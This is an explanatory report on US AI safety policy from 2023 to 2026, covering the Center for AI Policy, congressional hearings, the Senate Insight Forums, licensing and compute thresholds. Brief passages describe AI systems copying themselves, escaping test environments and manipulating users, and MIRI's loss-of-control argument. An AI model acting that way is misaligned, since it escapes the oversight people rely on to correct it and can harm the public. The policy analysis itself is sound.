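The Center for AI Policy began in June 2023 with four volunteers, none of whom had worked in politics. Its first leaders were Thomas Larsen (chief executive), Green-Lowe (legislative director) and Jakub Kraus (chief operating officer). According to *Introducing the Center for AI Policy*, its first money came from private donors and Lightspeed Grants. The founders wanted to give the US government a "stop button for AI", and they openly told policymakers that they were worried about extinction.

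The center's registration as a lobbying organisation took effect on 20 November 2023. Green-Lowe and Kraus are also listed individually as its lobbyists, effective 14 July and 1 August. Legis1, a site that tracks Congress, counted $483,720 of lobbying in the center's filings between December 2023 and early 2025, all by the center's own staff. A later Legis1 page gives $531,720 since 2024, from fewer filings, so about half a million dollars is a safer figure than either total. Because the filings start in December, very little of that money can have influenced policy in 2023.

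Larsen (2023) set out the center's proposals in an October statement to the federal National AI Advisory Committee. He asked for a registry of advanced AI chips, licences for frontier models, a regulator that could pause dangerous projects in an emergency, and more money for the Commerce Department bureau that enforces export controls.

ProPublica's *Lobbying by Center for AI Policy, Inc* lists the center's aim as supporting legislation to reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI, but the only bill it names is the AI Labeling Act of 2023. That bill would have required clear labels on AI-generated media, a measure with little connection to extinction risk. Google, Microsoft and Meta also lobbied on it, according to Raw Story.

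None of this produced a law. Members of Congress introduced at least 48 bills to regulate AI in 2023, by the Brennan Center's count. Neither chamber had voted on any of them when Raw Story reported the figure early the next year. In September 2024, ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress* described lawmakers and lobbyists who saw the inaction as a success for the industry's own campaign. Green-Lowe blames a historically unproductive Congress, distracted by wars, leadership fights and an election. Both explanations could be true, since an industry that wants no new rules benefits when Congress passes very little.

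By May 2025 the center had held 406 meetings with congressional offices, and he says three of those offices accepted its edits to their bills. The edits would, for example, have given a safety office more power or protected its officials' financial independence. No bill with those edits passed. He would not name the offices because that would breach Washington custom, so outsiders can't check his claim.

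The Center for AI Policy's public endorsements are easier to verify. It backed about a dozen bills, and three sponsors quoted it in their press releases. It was the only listed endorser of the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, a bill to spend $5 million on developing customer checks for companies that sell synthetic DNA. In *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks* (2024), it also welcomed a bill that Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced on 19 December 2024, two weeks before that Congress ended.

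Meeting staffers also changed what the center asked for. Green-Lowe found that talk of a ban or pause on superintelligence research led to "blank stares" and a quick end to the meeting, while proposals for mandatory safety audits brought invitations to return. To appeal to Republicans, the center's April 2025 model bill relied more on private auditors than the previous year's version, but it still let the government block a model after an inadequate audit.

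### How the Center for AI Policy ran out of money

In 2024 the Center for AI Policy found it easier to raise money than to recruit. Some donors wrote six-figure checks after a half-hour video call. *Support CAIP's Advocacy Work in 2025*, a funding appeal, names the Survival and Flourishing Fund as a recent supporter. The staff reached ten in January 2025, but then funding fell by more than half. By May, Green-Lowe had about $150,000 in cash, and payroll had brought the center's costs to $133,000 a month.

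Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund all turned Green-Lowe down. So did the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, although a profile by Impala lists its president, Nate Soares, as a member of the center's board. Green-Lowe says none of them gave him a specific criticism. Some preferred other projects, some had heard from third parties that the center was a poor use of money, and some no longer thought politics was an effective way to make AI safer.

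He thinks the movement spends too much on research and too little on advocacy. Readers of his appeal offered other explanations. One, who worked in government relations, suggested that press coverage linking AI safety groups to their donors, such as Politico's, had made wealthy people wary of supporting federal policy work, but did not know whether this had affected the center. Another suspected that funders with ties to AI companies avoid groups that might slow those companies down. That reader acknowledged that Tallinn is an exception, because he invested early in Anthropic and still supported the center.

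The center closed after the appeal failed to raise enough. Its own mistakes had contributed. It hired too quickly, put some people in the wrong jobs, and lost two founding members early amid disagreements over strategy. The refusals still do not fit well with the theory that billionaires were buying AI laws, because the movement's largest donor would not fund the center even though it asked Congress more openly than any other group for binding rules against catastrophe.

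## Testimony in Congress and at the Senate AI Insight Forums

Testifying before Congress was harder than meeting with congressional staff, because committees choose their witnesses. Any group could request a staff meeting, and the Center for AI Policy did so hundreds of times. None of the eleven people who testified at the three main hearings on advanced AI in 2023 worked for an AI safety nonprofit. Congress heard about extinction risk mostly from AI company executives and university professors.

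### Altman, Marcus and Montgomery on 16 May

Senator Richard Blumenthal opened the Judiciary subcommittee's hearing by playing a statement written by ChatGPT and spoken by software that had cloned his voice. The witnesses were Sam Altman of OpenAI, Christina Montgomery of IBM, and Gary Marcus, a retired New York University professor known for criticizing current AI systems.

Catastrophic risk came up almost by accident. The official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), shows Blumenthal quoting Altman's earlier remark that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", then suggesting that Altman "may have had in mind the effect on jobs". Altman talked about jobs. He said that the industry could "cause significant harm to the world" only after Marcus pointed out that Altman had not named his worst fear.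 Altman added that this could happen in many ways, but did not describe any.

Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana asked the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might kill everyone, and to name two or three rules they would make. Altman wanted an agency to license the most capable models, safety tests that included checking whether a model could copy itself and escape, and independent audits. Marcus wanted a safety review before companies released a product to 100 million people, an agency that could recall products, and more research on trustworthy AI. Montgomery preferred rules for particular uses of AI and more disclosure about how companies train their models.

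Several senators liked the idea of an agency. Lindsey Graham compared it to the commission that licenses nuclear plants, and Peter Welch said Congress could not keep up with technology without one. Dick Durbin said he could not recall large companies ever having pleaded with senators to regulate them. Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, objected that agencies usually end up controlled by the industries they regulate, and he proposed letting people who had been harmed sue AI companies instead.

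Hawley's list of dangers covered jobs, privacy, manipulation and elections, but not extinction. He did ask about the Future of Life Institute's pause letter. Marcus had signed it but said he took it "spiritually, not literally", and would rather delay product releases than research. Altman said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months, but he thought safety standards mattered more than a pause of fixed length. The institute took part only through a memorandum, which Blumenthal put in the record with nine other documents, including letters from Stability AI and a technology trade group.

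### Matheny before the House Science Committee on 22 June

Jason Matheny of RAND and Dewey Murdick of CSET, two of the five witnesses at the House hearing, led organisations that Open Philanthropy funded. The other three were a venture capitalist, the head of the open-source AI company Hugging Face, and Rumman Chowdhury, then a fellow at Harvard.

In his opening statement, which appears in Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), Matheny did not mention extinction. He warned that a major AI accident or misuse could cost the United States its lead, much as nuclear accidents had set back nuclear power. Safety could instead be a selling point, as it had been for American aircraft and medicines. He recommended:

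- research on evaluating AI systems, on making them follow a set of values in all situations, and on controls built into chips to prevent the development of unsafe large models
- cash prizes for progress in AI safety
- risk assessments before developers train very large models, and safety tests before they deploy them
- enough money for NIST to continue its work on AI risk and international standards
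- compulsory reports on very large computing clusters, training runs and models, "such as those involving over 10 to the 26 operations", along with customer checks and security rules in federal contracts

Matheny thus publicly stated the reporting threshold that appeared in Biden's October order three months before his colleague Jeff Alstott gave it to the Senate. This strengthens the case that RAND supplied the figure. It also makes RAND's influence look less hidden, since anyone at the White House could have taken the number from a public hearing.

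The committee's leaders were more cautious than Blumenthal's subcommittee. Frank Lucas, the chairman, opened by talking about competition with China and wanted safeguards "without overregulation". Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat, said that "some have even posited existential risks" and that regulation might be necessary, but she singled out copyright as the challenge to discuss. Shahin Farshchi, an investor at Lux Capital, worried that Google, Amazon and Microsoft would use their computing resources to dominate the market, and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face argued for openness.

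### Amodei, Bengio and Russell on 25 July

Blumenthal's July witnesses were much more alarmed than the ones he had called in May. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said his company had spent six months studying biological weapons with outside experts. He said current models could already help, though "incompletely and unreliably", with some of the steps in making such weapons that people cannot learn from Google or textbooks. If progress continued at the same pace, he saw a substantial risk that models would fill in all the missing steps within two to three years. He asked for tighter control of the chip supply chain, compulsory safety tests before release, and public money to improve the tests.

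Yoshua Bengio told the senators that he and many other researchers had cut their estimates of how long AI would take to match human intelligence from decades or centuries to a few years or decades. He wanted licences and much more safety research. He also wanted work on defences against "rogue" AI, because some people would ignore any rules. He estimated that good regulation could make a rogue AI perhaps 100 times less likely, but this figure is necessarily rough because there is no record of past cases to calculate it from.

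Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, said an AI might cause harm without anyone intending it, because people give it a goal that leaves out something they care about and it pursues that goal anyway. He gave the example of social media algorithms, which developers trained to maximise clicks and which learned to manipulate users. With large language models, he said, developers do not even know what the goals are. He proposed a compulsory off switch for systems that break into other computers or copy themselves. He also proposed recalls for products that break the rules, which would give companies a strong financial reason to find out how their systems work.

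In May, Blumenthal called job losses his biggest nightmare. By July he spoke of "potentially even human extinction" and asked about an AI that decided on its own to poison Washington's water supply. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), the record of the July hearing, shows that he had also concluded that the country needed a regulator that would do its own research on countermeasures. The Center for AI Safety published its extinction statement between the two hearings, and he noted that many experts besides his witnesses had warned of an existential threat. The statement may have influenced him, but so may the witnesses' written testimony, which he had read before the hearing. He still ruled out a pause, because he thought AI had become a gold rush that nobody would stop.

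His colleagues mostly raised their existing concerns. Hawley said the "true nightmare" was AI in the hands of two or three corporations. He questioned Amodei about Google's stake in Anthropic, then turned to chips from Taiwan and to Kenyan workers who had earned as little as $1.46 an hour screening violent text for ChatGPT. Amy Klobuchar asked about faked election videos and telephone scams, and Marsha Blackburn asked about privacy and Nashville's musicians.

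Safety groups were pleased with the hearing. The Center for AI Policy commended the "substantive discussion of existential risks" in *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* (2023). In the Future of Life Institute's response, *US Senate Hearing 'Oversight of AI*, Aguirre (2023) urged Congress to regulate advanced AI immediately. But the subcommittee had called no witness who thought the danger was exaggerated, so the agreement among the three witnesses is weak evidence of what AI researchers in general believed.

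### Nine meetings behind closed doors

Chuck Schumer announced the AI Insight Forums in June, saying that ordinary committee hearings were not enough for a technology moving this fast. He hosted them with Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three senators whose AI fellows Politico later wrote about. The forums were invitation-only and were closed to the press and public. The first, on 13 September, was scheduled for about six hours, and later ones usually for two or three.

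The hosts asked guests for written statements of up to five pages and published them. There was no public transcript, so most of what outsiders know about the conversations comes from Miller's *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (2023). Miller interviewed participants and listed who came.

The table covers the 143 seats at the second to ninth forums, based on Miller's lists. It classifies each guest by the first current organisation listed beside their name. Investors, consultancies, law firms and trade associations count as companies. Think tanks and professional associations count as civil society, unless they are AI safety nonprofits.

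| Type of guest | Seats, forums 2–9 | Share | Seats, forum 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 58 | 41% | 7 |
| Civil society | 43 | 30% | 4 |
| Universities | 19 | 13% | 4 |
| Trade unions | 13 | 9% | 1 |
| AI safety nonprofits | 3 | 2% | 1 |
| Officials, former officials and individuals | 7 | 5% | 0 |
| **Total** | **143** | **100%** | **17** |

The three people from AI safety nonprofits were Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Mackenzie Arnold of the Legal Priorities Project. Arnold's group is a borderline case, and his forum was about privacy and liability. Including everyone Miller lists with a post at CSET or CNAS, the think tanks that took money for AI safety work, would raise the number to seven, or 5 per cent.

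Judging by the count, the Open Philanthropy fellows in the hosts' offices had little success in filling the guest list with allies, if they tried. But affiliation is an imperfect guide to opinion. Bengio and Russell count as academics, and the guests from OpenAI and Anthropic count as company representatives, although the heads of both companies had signed the extinction statement.

The table omits the first forum because Miller names only some of its 22 guests. About 60 per cent of them were well-known figures from technology companies, including Altman, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Counting that forum would raise the companies' share of all seats to about 43 per cent.

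### Objections to the format

More than 65 senators attended the first forum, where they could listen but not ask questions. Elizabeth Warren, who attended, called closed sessions for technology giants a "terrible precedent" for writing laws and asked why even the press had to stay out. Some reporters described the event as political theatre. Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, had expected a "nothingburger" but said she had learned a lot.

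Julia Stoyanovich, a New York University professor who attended the fourth forum, was unhappy that the most visible meeting was also unbalanced, but glad that later ones included a wider range of people. The fourth forum had seven guests from industry by Miller's count, but also civil rights groups and several critics of the industry. The ninth, on national security, was again lopsided, with two civil liberties groups and one union among many technology and defence companies.

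Privacy allowed a freer conversation than a hearing, where senators question witnesses in turn, but it did not ensure that everyone had a fair chance to speak. Several people at the fourth forum told Miller that the chief executive of Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, got a notable amount of time. Dominique Harrison, who studies racial equity in technology, wanted to answer the banks' claims about AI in lending but had no time to speak again.

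The published statements show what each guest wanted the government to do, but not which ideas interested the senators or which objections went unanswered. Those details would help most in judging anyone's influence.

### The forum on "doomsday scenarios"

The eighth forum, "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios", took place on the morning of 6 December. Tammy Baldwin and Alex Padilla were the only senators who attended besides the hosts. Schumer set aside an hour for the risks and an hour for solutions (*Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, 2023). He began by giving each of the 17 guests 30 seconds to state their "p(doom)" and "p(hope)", their estimates of the chances that artificial general intelligence would end in disaster or go well.

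Bourgon gave a figure in the double digits but told Miller he did not find exact numbers useful, since any probability in that range was unacceptable. *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* (Bourgon, 2023) begins with chess, where machines became much better than people soon after scientists automated it. He expected the same with science, persuasion and the pursuit of power. He argued that developers "grow" modern AI systems through training rather than building them piece by piece, so they cannot explain why a system does what it does and therefore have no reliable way to make its goals match people's. He concluded that human extinction is the most likely outcome if they build something smarter than humans before solving that problem.

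The argument does not depend on AI being hostile. Humans have wiped out many species without hating them, because human goals conflicted with those species' needs. Bourgon did not think the systems of 2023 were an existential threat. Someone could accept all his claims about AI's future abilities and still doubt the final step, that not understanding a system leads to losing control of it for good.

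His remedies went well beyond what Altman or Amodei had asked for. He wanted a coalition of countries that would not build smarter-than-human AI, or allow anyone else to, until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe. Its members would keep the most advanced chips in a limited number of monitored sites, with no exception for armies. At home he asked for an office with the power to license frontier models, a registry of advanced chips, and more money to enforce export controls. The Center for AI Policy had made the same three requests in October.

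Hodan Omaar, a policy analyst at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, was the most explicit sceptic. In her *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023), she traced most predictions of catastrophe to fears of "God-like AI" and called it misleading to claim that developers are playing God. She argued that people have often said a new technology would escape human control and destroy humanity, and that policymakers should stay clear-eyed about grandiose, uncertain claims. She declined to give a number for p(doom) but told Miller that she put it in the same range as other hypothetical, unproven risks, such as a particle accelerator creating a black hole.

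Her comparison is a fair warning against treating every frightening possibility as likely, but it fits AI less well in one respect. Physicists could answer the black hole fear with a well-tested theory and the fact that cosmic rays had been producing similar collisions for billions of years. Bourgon complained that AI developers had nothing comparable. Russell made a similar point after the meeting, saying that many guests said there was no risk but nobody claimed to know how to control a superhuman system.

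Russell also noticed that the people who put p(doom) at zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest in AI. The guests included Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Andrew Ng of AI Fund, though Russell named no one. His remark is suggestive but doesn't settle who was right, because people who believe AI is safe are more likely to invest in it, and a nonprofit that exists to prevent a catastrophe has its own reasons to think one is coming.

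Okezue Bell, president of the youth group Fidutam, thought the sharpest disagreement was about whether artificial general intelligence should be the main worry. His group argued that discrimination and disinformation could themselves grow into large-scale disasters. Guests also discussed whether companies such as OpenAI were encouraging alarm to win rules that would keep out competitors. Attendees told Miller that the guests quickly dismissed this theory, though OpenAI and Anthropic were among them.

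Afterwards, Schumer told reporters that the panel had taken a calmer approach than many experts who warn about AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *'Doomsday' artificial intelligence*. Bourgon was encouraged that senators were discussing the subject seriously at all.

### What reached the roadmap

In May 2024, the four hosts, who called themselves the Senate AI Working Group, published their conclusions as a 31-page roadmap for Senate committees. They renamed the eighth forum "Safeguarding Against AI Risks" in the roadmap's list of forums, but still mentioned "potential doomsday scenarios" in the introduction among the reasons for their work.

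The table compares the main safety requests from the hearings and the eighth forum with the roadmap.

| Request | Who made it | Treatment in the roadmap |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory tests before release | Altman, Amodei | Committees should work out when to require them; companies should test voluntarily |
| Licences for the most capable models | Altman, Bengio, Bourgon | Absent |
| More money for NIST's work on AI | Matheny, Amodei, Bourgon | Supported |
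| More money to enforce export controls | Bourgon | Supported |
| Safety controls built into chips | Matheny | Officials should study whether security features on chips are feasible |
| A registry of advanced chips | Bourgon | Absent |
| An international ban on smarter-than-human AI until it is safe | Bourgon | Absent |

The only requests the senators kept intact were for funding. They either turned proposals to restrict companies into questions for further study or left them out. Licensing had the widest support of the proposals they left out. Altman, Marcus, Bengio and Russell had all backed it under oath, and Blumenthal and Hawley had proposed their own version.

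The four senators used mild language on most subjects, including privacy and elections, and not only on the concerns of safety groups. They could not write bills on behalf of the committees, so they "encouraged" the committees to act. Schumer had already said that drafting comprehensive bipartisan legislation would be "exceedingly ambitious", as Fortune (2023) reported at the end of the forums.

The national security section had a separate passage on artificial general intelligence. The senators asked committees to define it better, estimate how likely and how dangerous it was, and then design a policy based on those findings. This was progress for people who had spent years trying to get Congress to take the idea seriously, but it imposed no requirements on companies.

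The roadmap was most specific about spending. The senators wanted the federal government to spend at least $32 billion a year on AI innovation outside defence. They took that figure from a national commission chaired by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, who had attended the first and last forums.

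## Proposals for licences, registration and computing thresholds

The Senate roadmap does not mention licensing, but in 2023 the idea had supporters who agreed on little else, including OpenAI, a Republican senator hostile to large technology companies, and nonprofits that wanted to stop OpenAI's core work. These supporters did not all mean the same thing by licensing. Strictly, a licensing system requires a developer to wait for the government's permission, while registration only requires it to tell the government what it is building. Many proposals combined the two or fell in between.

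### From notification to permission

The Future of Life Institute published *Policymaking In The Pause* (2023) on 12 April, three weeks after its open letter. Its seven recommendations, listed in Stein-Perlman's *FLI report* (2023), were compulsory third-party audits and certification, control over access to computing power, national AI agencies, liability for harm, measures against model leaks, funding for safety research, and standards for AI-generated content. Certification and control over computing power would both require companies to get permission before going ahead. Green-Lowe's complaint that the movement had no concrete policy to offer that spring is therefore a little harsh, though a policy brief needs much more work before a senator's office can introduce it as a bill.

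In July, 24 authors from nonprofits, universities and AI companies published a more cautious plan. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed that governments start with safety standards and with reporting that would show regulators what developers were doing. If voluntary compliance failed, a supervisory authority could fine companies or bar them from the market. The paper treated licences as a last step, justified only for the most dangerous activities and only where other rules looked inadequate. It said that requiring them for the AI systems of 2023 might burden developers out of proportion to the risk.

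Anderljung and colleagues also separated a licence to release a model from a licence to train one. A release licence resembles drug approval, in which a company tests a product before selling it. But thieves can steal a model before its release, and a company can use a powerful model internally without selling it, so they thought a training licence might also be needed. As precedents, they cited experimental aircraft, which need a special certificate even for test flights, and a federal programme that registers and inspects most people who hold dangerous pathogens.

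Staff of the nonprofits GovAI and CNAS contributed to the paper alongside staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The acknowledgements thank Holden Karnofsky and Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy. Contributors did not have to endorse every claim, and their employers did not endorse the paper. A footnote quotes Jason Matheny of RAND as saying "I think we need a licensing regime", which went further than Biden's later executive order.

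OpenAI had gone further in public than the July paper did. Altman asked senators for a licensing agency in May, and six days later he and two colleagues wrote in a blog post that companies and open-source projects should be free to build models below a significant capability threshold without licences or audits. Microsoft endorsed licensing the same month. Google preferred to leave oversight with existing regulators.

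Senators Blumenthal and Hawley announced their framework for an AI law on 8 September. Companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4, or models used for high-risk purposes such as facial recognition, would have to register with an independent oversight body and obtain a licence from it. The framework therefore addressed present harms as well as future ones. Licence holders would have to test models before release and report harmful incidents. Hawley had warned in May that industries end up controlling their regulators, and the framework called for strict conflict-of-interest rules for the body's staff. It would also let people sue AI companies, which was the remedy Hawley preferred.

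The Center for AI Policy published a model bill in April 2024, based on its earlier calls for licences and an emergency power to pause projects. The bill would have created a Frontier AI Systems Administration to issue permits for the riskiest systems.

| Requirement | What the developer faces | Supporters in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Registration and reporting | Must tell the government about large models or training runs | Matheny, Anderljung and colleagues |
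| Compulsory audits | Must let outsiders check its models | Future of Life Institute, Altman |
| Enforced safety standards | Risks fines or exclusion from the market | Anderljung and colleagues |
| Licence | Cannot proceed without permission | Altman, Microsoft, Blumenthal and Hawley, Center for AI Policy, MIRI; Anderljung and colleagues for the highest risks only |
| Emergency pause | Must stop when a regulator orders it | Center for AI Policy |
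| International ban | Cannot build smarter-than-human AI until scientists agree it is safe | MIRI |

Nonprofits and the companies that favoured regulation both wanted special rules for the most capable models, safety tests before release, and some outside scrutiny. They disagreed about what should happen when nobody could show that a model was safe. OpenAI and MIRI could both testify in favour of "licensing" without noticing how differently they understood it. OpenAI saw a licence as a condition that a careful company would meet and then carry on, while MIRI would have wanted applications to build smarter-than-human AI refused for years.

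Anderljung and colleagues cite an American poll from January 2022 in which 52 per cent supported a regulator that would approve certain AI systems in advance, as the Food and Drug Administration does with medicines. They also cite a later survey, from April, that found 70 per cent support.

### Counting the operations

Every one of these schemes needs a way to decide which models it covers. The usual answer was a compute threshold, an amount of calculation used in training above which a rule applies. A developer can estimate the amount with a short formula:

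$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

Here *C* is the number of operations, *N* the number of parameters, and *D* the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. For each token, the computer multiplies by each parameter and adds the result, which is two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters then takes about four more.

Take a model with 500 billion parameters. Each token costs 6 × 500 billion, or 3 × 10¹² operations. The model therefore reaches 10²⁶ operations, the American threshold, after

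$$\frac{10^{26}}{3 \times 10^{12}} \approx 3.3 \times 10^{13}$$

tokens, or 33 trillion. It reaches 10²⁵ operations, the European threshold, after about 3.3 trillion. A model with twice as many parameters would reach each threshold with half as much text.

OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Its training took about 3 × 10²³ operations, roughly a three-hundredth of the American threshold. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, had 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its total of 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations was above the European threshold and well below the American one. The formula needs adjusting for models that use only some of their parameters on each token, and it leaves out the later stages of training, which have grown more important since 2023.

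The threshold of 10²⁶ operations was a rough proxy for danger. Compute was attractive because a company knows how much it will use before training starts. Anderljung and colleagues wanted rules for models that *could* have dangerous abilities, because some precautions have to begin before anyone can test for those abilities. More training compute had also tended to produce more capable models. Very large runs need thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and inspectors can find chips more easily than ideas or talent.

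The same paper called compute an "initial way" to identify the relevant models, but noted that better data and new algorithms could also produce leading performance. Altman told senators in May that a compute threshold would be the easiest option, though it might have to fall as algorithms improved. He preferred to define the abilities that would trigger a licence, such as helping to create new biological agents, but admitted this was harder.

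The American threshold was the one Matheny and Alstott had given Congress before Biden signed his order. It was high enough to exclude existing products but would cover the next generation of models. In December, European negotiators settled on a threshold one-tenth as large.

### Would licences protect the largest companies?

Critics of licensing argued that established companies stood to gain from it. A licence imposes costs, such as the salaries of lawyers and safety testers, that are no lower for small firms. OpenAI could easily pay them, but a start-up might not be able to. Regulators would also depend on the leading companies for technical knowledge, which would give those companies a good chance of shaping the rules. Regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the firms they govern, usually begins this way.

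Supporters took seriously the danger that regulation could strengthen incumbents. Anderljung and colleagues wrote that this can happen even when regulators have enough expertise. They suggested subsidising smaller developers, making former regulators wait before joining companies they had overseen, and involving a wide range of interest groups in rulemaking. But the reply politicians heard most often was simply that, with a high enough threshold, small firms would never need a licence.

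Rough arithmetic supports this. One of Nvidia's H100 chips performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in a large training run, so 10²⁶ operations take about 70 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, the chips alone cost around $140 million. A company that can spend that much on one model is not a small firm. At 10²⁵ operations, the cost falls to about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford.

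The 2023 proposals mostly left the required tests vague, so nobody could estimate with confidence what a licence would cost. As an illustration, if compliance took ten specialists at $300,000 each, it would cost $3 million a year. That would add 2 per cent to the cost of a 10²⁶ run and more than 20 per cent to the cost of a 10²⁵ run. The reply to the critics is therefore strong for the American threshold and much weaker for the European one. The reply also leaves out the effect of delay. A large company can sell its older models during a three-month wait for approval, while a start-up with a single product may run out of money.

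Thresholds also do not help competition among the companies above them. A new firm that raised enough money to challenge OpenAI would need a licence just as it became a serious rival.

Companies' lobbying is a second test of the theory, since incumbents should want licences if licences mainly protect them. In 2023 they disagreed, and OpenAI's support for an agency was unusual enough to surprise senators. The later record in California fits the theory even less well. According to the California State Assembly, Encode Justice, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 53, a 2025 bill on frontier models. Two of these groups had co-sponsored the vetoed SB 1047. SB 53 did not require licences, but its drafts included independent audits from 2030.

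To meet opponents' objections, legislators dropped the audits and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. A later analysis by the California State Assembly lists both changes, along with the exclusion of models below the compute threshold. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening of the bill to technology industry lobbying. An industry that wanted to burden its smaller rivals would probably not have asked for a higher revenue threshold and fewer duties.

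That counts against one kind of capture, in which large firms use costly rules to keep others out, but it is consistent with another, in which they get rules that cost them little. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Markup Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found a similar pattern in a framework OpenAI proposed in 2026. OpenAI had worked out preemption, under which a federal law would override state laws, far more fully than the thresholds, the measurement methods or the institutions that would assess models.

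Anthropic doesn't fit either theory well. Its *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* suggested exempting developers below about $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in research or capital spending. By June 2026 the company wanted more regulation, and its *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes rules for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, but only if the developer earns more than $500 million from AI or spends more than $1 billion on AI research and development. Under this proposal, governments could block dangerous releases. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* contrasts this position with that of competitors who lobby against oversight.

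A company that asks for regulators to have power over its own releases takes a commercial risk, but it may also expect to pass the tests more easily than its rivals. Commentators at Fudan University thought Amodei's accompanying essay presented early compliance to investors as an advantage for the firm. The revenue test exempts start-ups whatever they build, which makes a simple accusation of regulatory capture hard to sustain, although it does not exempt a well-financed challenger.

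### What governments enacted

None of these proposals led to a licensing requirement in the United States. Biden's executive order, which Trump later revoked, required only reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. This amounted to registration, the mildest of the measures proposed in 2023.

The EU's AI Act went further, presuming that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it took more than 10²⁵ operations to train. The developer must notify the European Commission and can argue that the model is safe enough to avoid the label, but the Commission can reject the argument. Developers of models with the label must evaluate them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. They do not need a licence first, although the Commission can later restrict a model or order its withdrawal. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the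 Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the EU can also give smaller models the label, so a company cannot avoid it simply by staying under the threshold.

The computing threshold in Biden's executive order outlasted the order itself in the United States. CSIS traces the high compute thresholds in later American bills to that order. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it took effect in 2026, as the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) confirms. California, New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315) have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

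These laws rely on disclosure. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes how SB 53 leaves companies to design their own safety practices and publish the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. The idea is to gather facts about the risks before deciding on stricter rules. Anderljung and colleagues wanted to start in much the same way, by making sure regulators could see what was happening, and their paper also warned against rushing. GovAI employed Anderljung, the paper's lead author.

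California may soon move towards requiring permission. In September 2026 Newsom signed a law to certify independent organisations that assess AI models for safety. Two months later his administration recommended state safety standards, compulsory outside testing throughout training and deployment, and a power to order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) also describes a proposed power to cap the use of AI to design its own successors. Gillian Hadfield, one of the 24 contributors to the July 2023 paper, was one of the four experts who advised on the administration's report. The legislature has not adopted the recommendations. They respond to recent incidents in which models escaped their test environments, which gave officials a reason for stronger rules that nobody had in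 2023.

### Frontier models below the threshold

On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that set new performance records (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). Kaplan credits rapid progress in algorithms. The disclosure seriously weakens the case for the compute threshold.

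According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum post about the disclosure, Anthropic clarified that the figure includes the later stages of training. Omitting those stages therefore does not explain the low total. In a reply to the post, the forum user Vladimir Nesov pointed out that "most" allows for exceptions, and that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10²⁶.

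That distinction matters under SB 53. A company becomes a frontier developer when it trains, or starts to train, a model above the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. If Anthropic has done so, its general duties continue. But a developer must publish a report on a new model only if that model is itself above the threshold, so a record-setting model below it could be released without a report. Anthropic may publish one anyway, as it has long done, but the law would not require a less careful company to do so.

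Nesov's reply also gives an example of how more efficient training weakens the threshold. If a model needed 3 × 10²⁶ operations and new methods made training three times as efficient, a developer could match that model with 10²⁶ operations. Another improvement of the same size would reduce the figure to about 3.3 × 10²⁵, far below the American threshold but still above the European one. A third improvement would reduce it to about 1.1 × 10²⁵. Because the legal threshold stays the same, developers can train more capable models each year without reaching it.

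This weakens the argument that thresholds protect small firms. In 2023 a single threshold could cover the most capable models and exempt everyone else, because only a few companies could afford to build them. Lowering the threshold now to keep up with the best models would start to cover smaller developers, but leaving it unchanged would miss some of the models legislators meant to regulate. Anthropic's proposal to combine a 10²⁵ threshold with a revenue test is one way to address this, though it would exempt a small, well-advised laboratory with a dangerous model and no customers.

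The disclosure is a bigger problem for plans that rely on compute to enforce an international agreement. backslashN worried that if developers need fewer chips than expected, unmonitored computing clusters could soon train dangerous models. Another commenter thought secret projects would be easier to run than one such plan assumed, which would shorten any pause. Nesov was less alarmed, because the most dangerous abilities may still require very large training runs. His estimates of particular models' sizes are guesses, so the question is still open.

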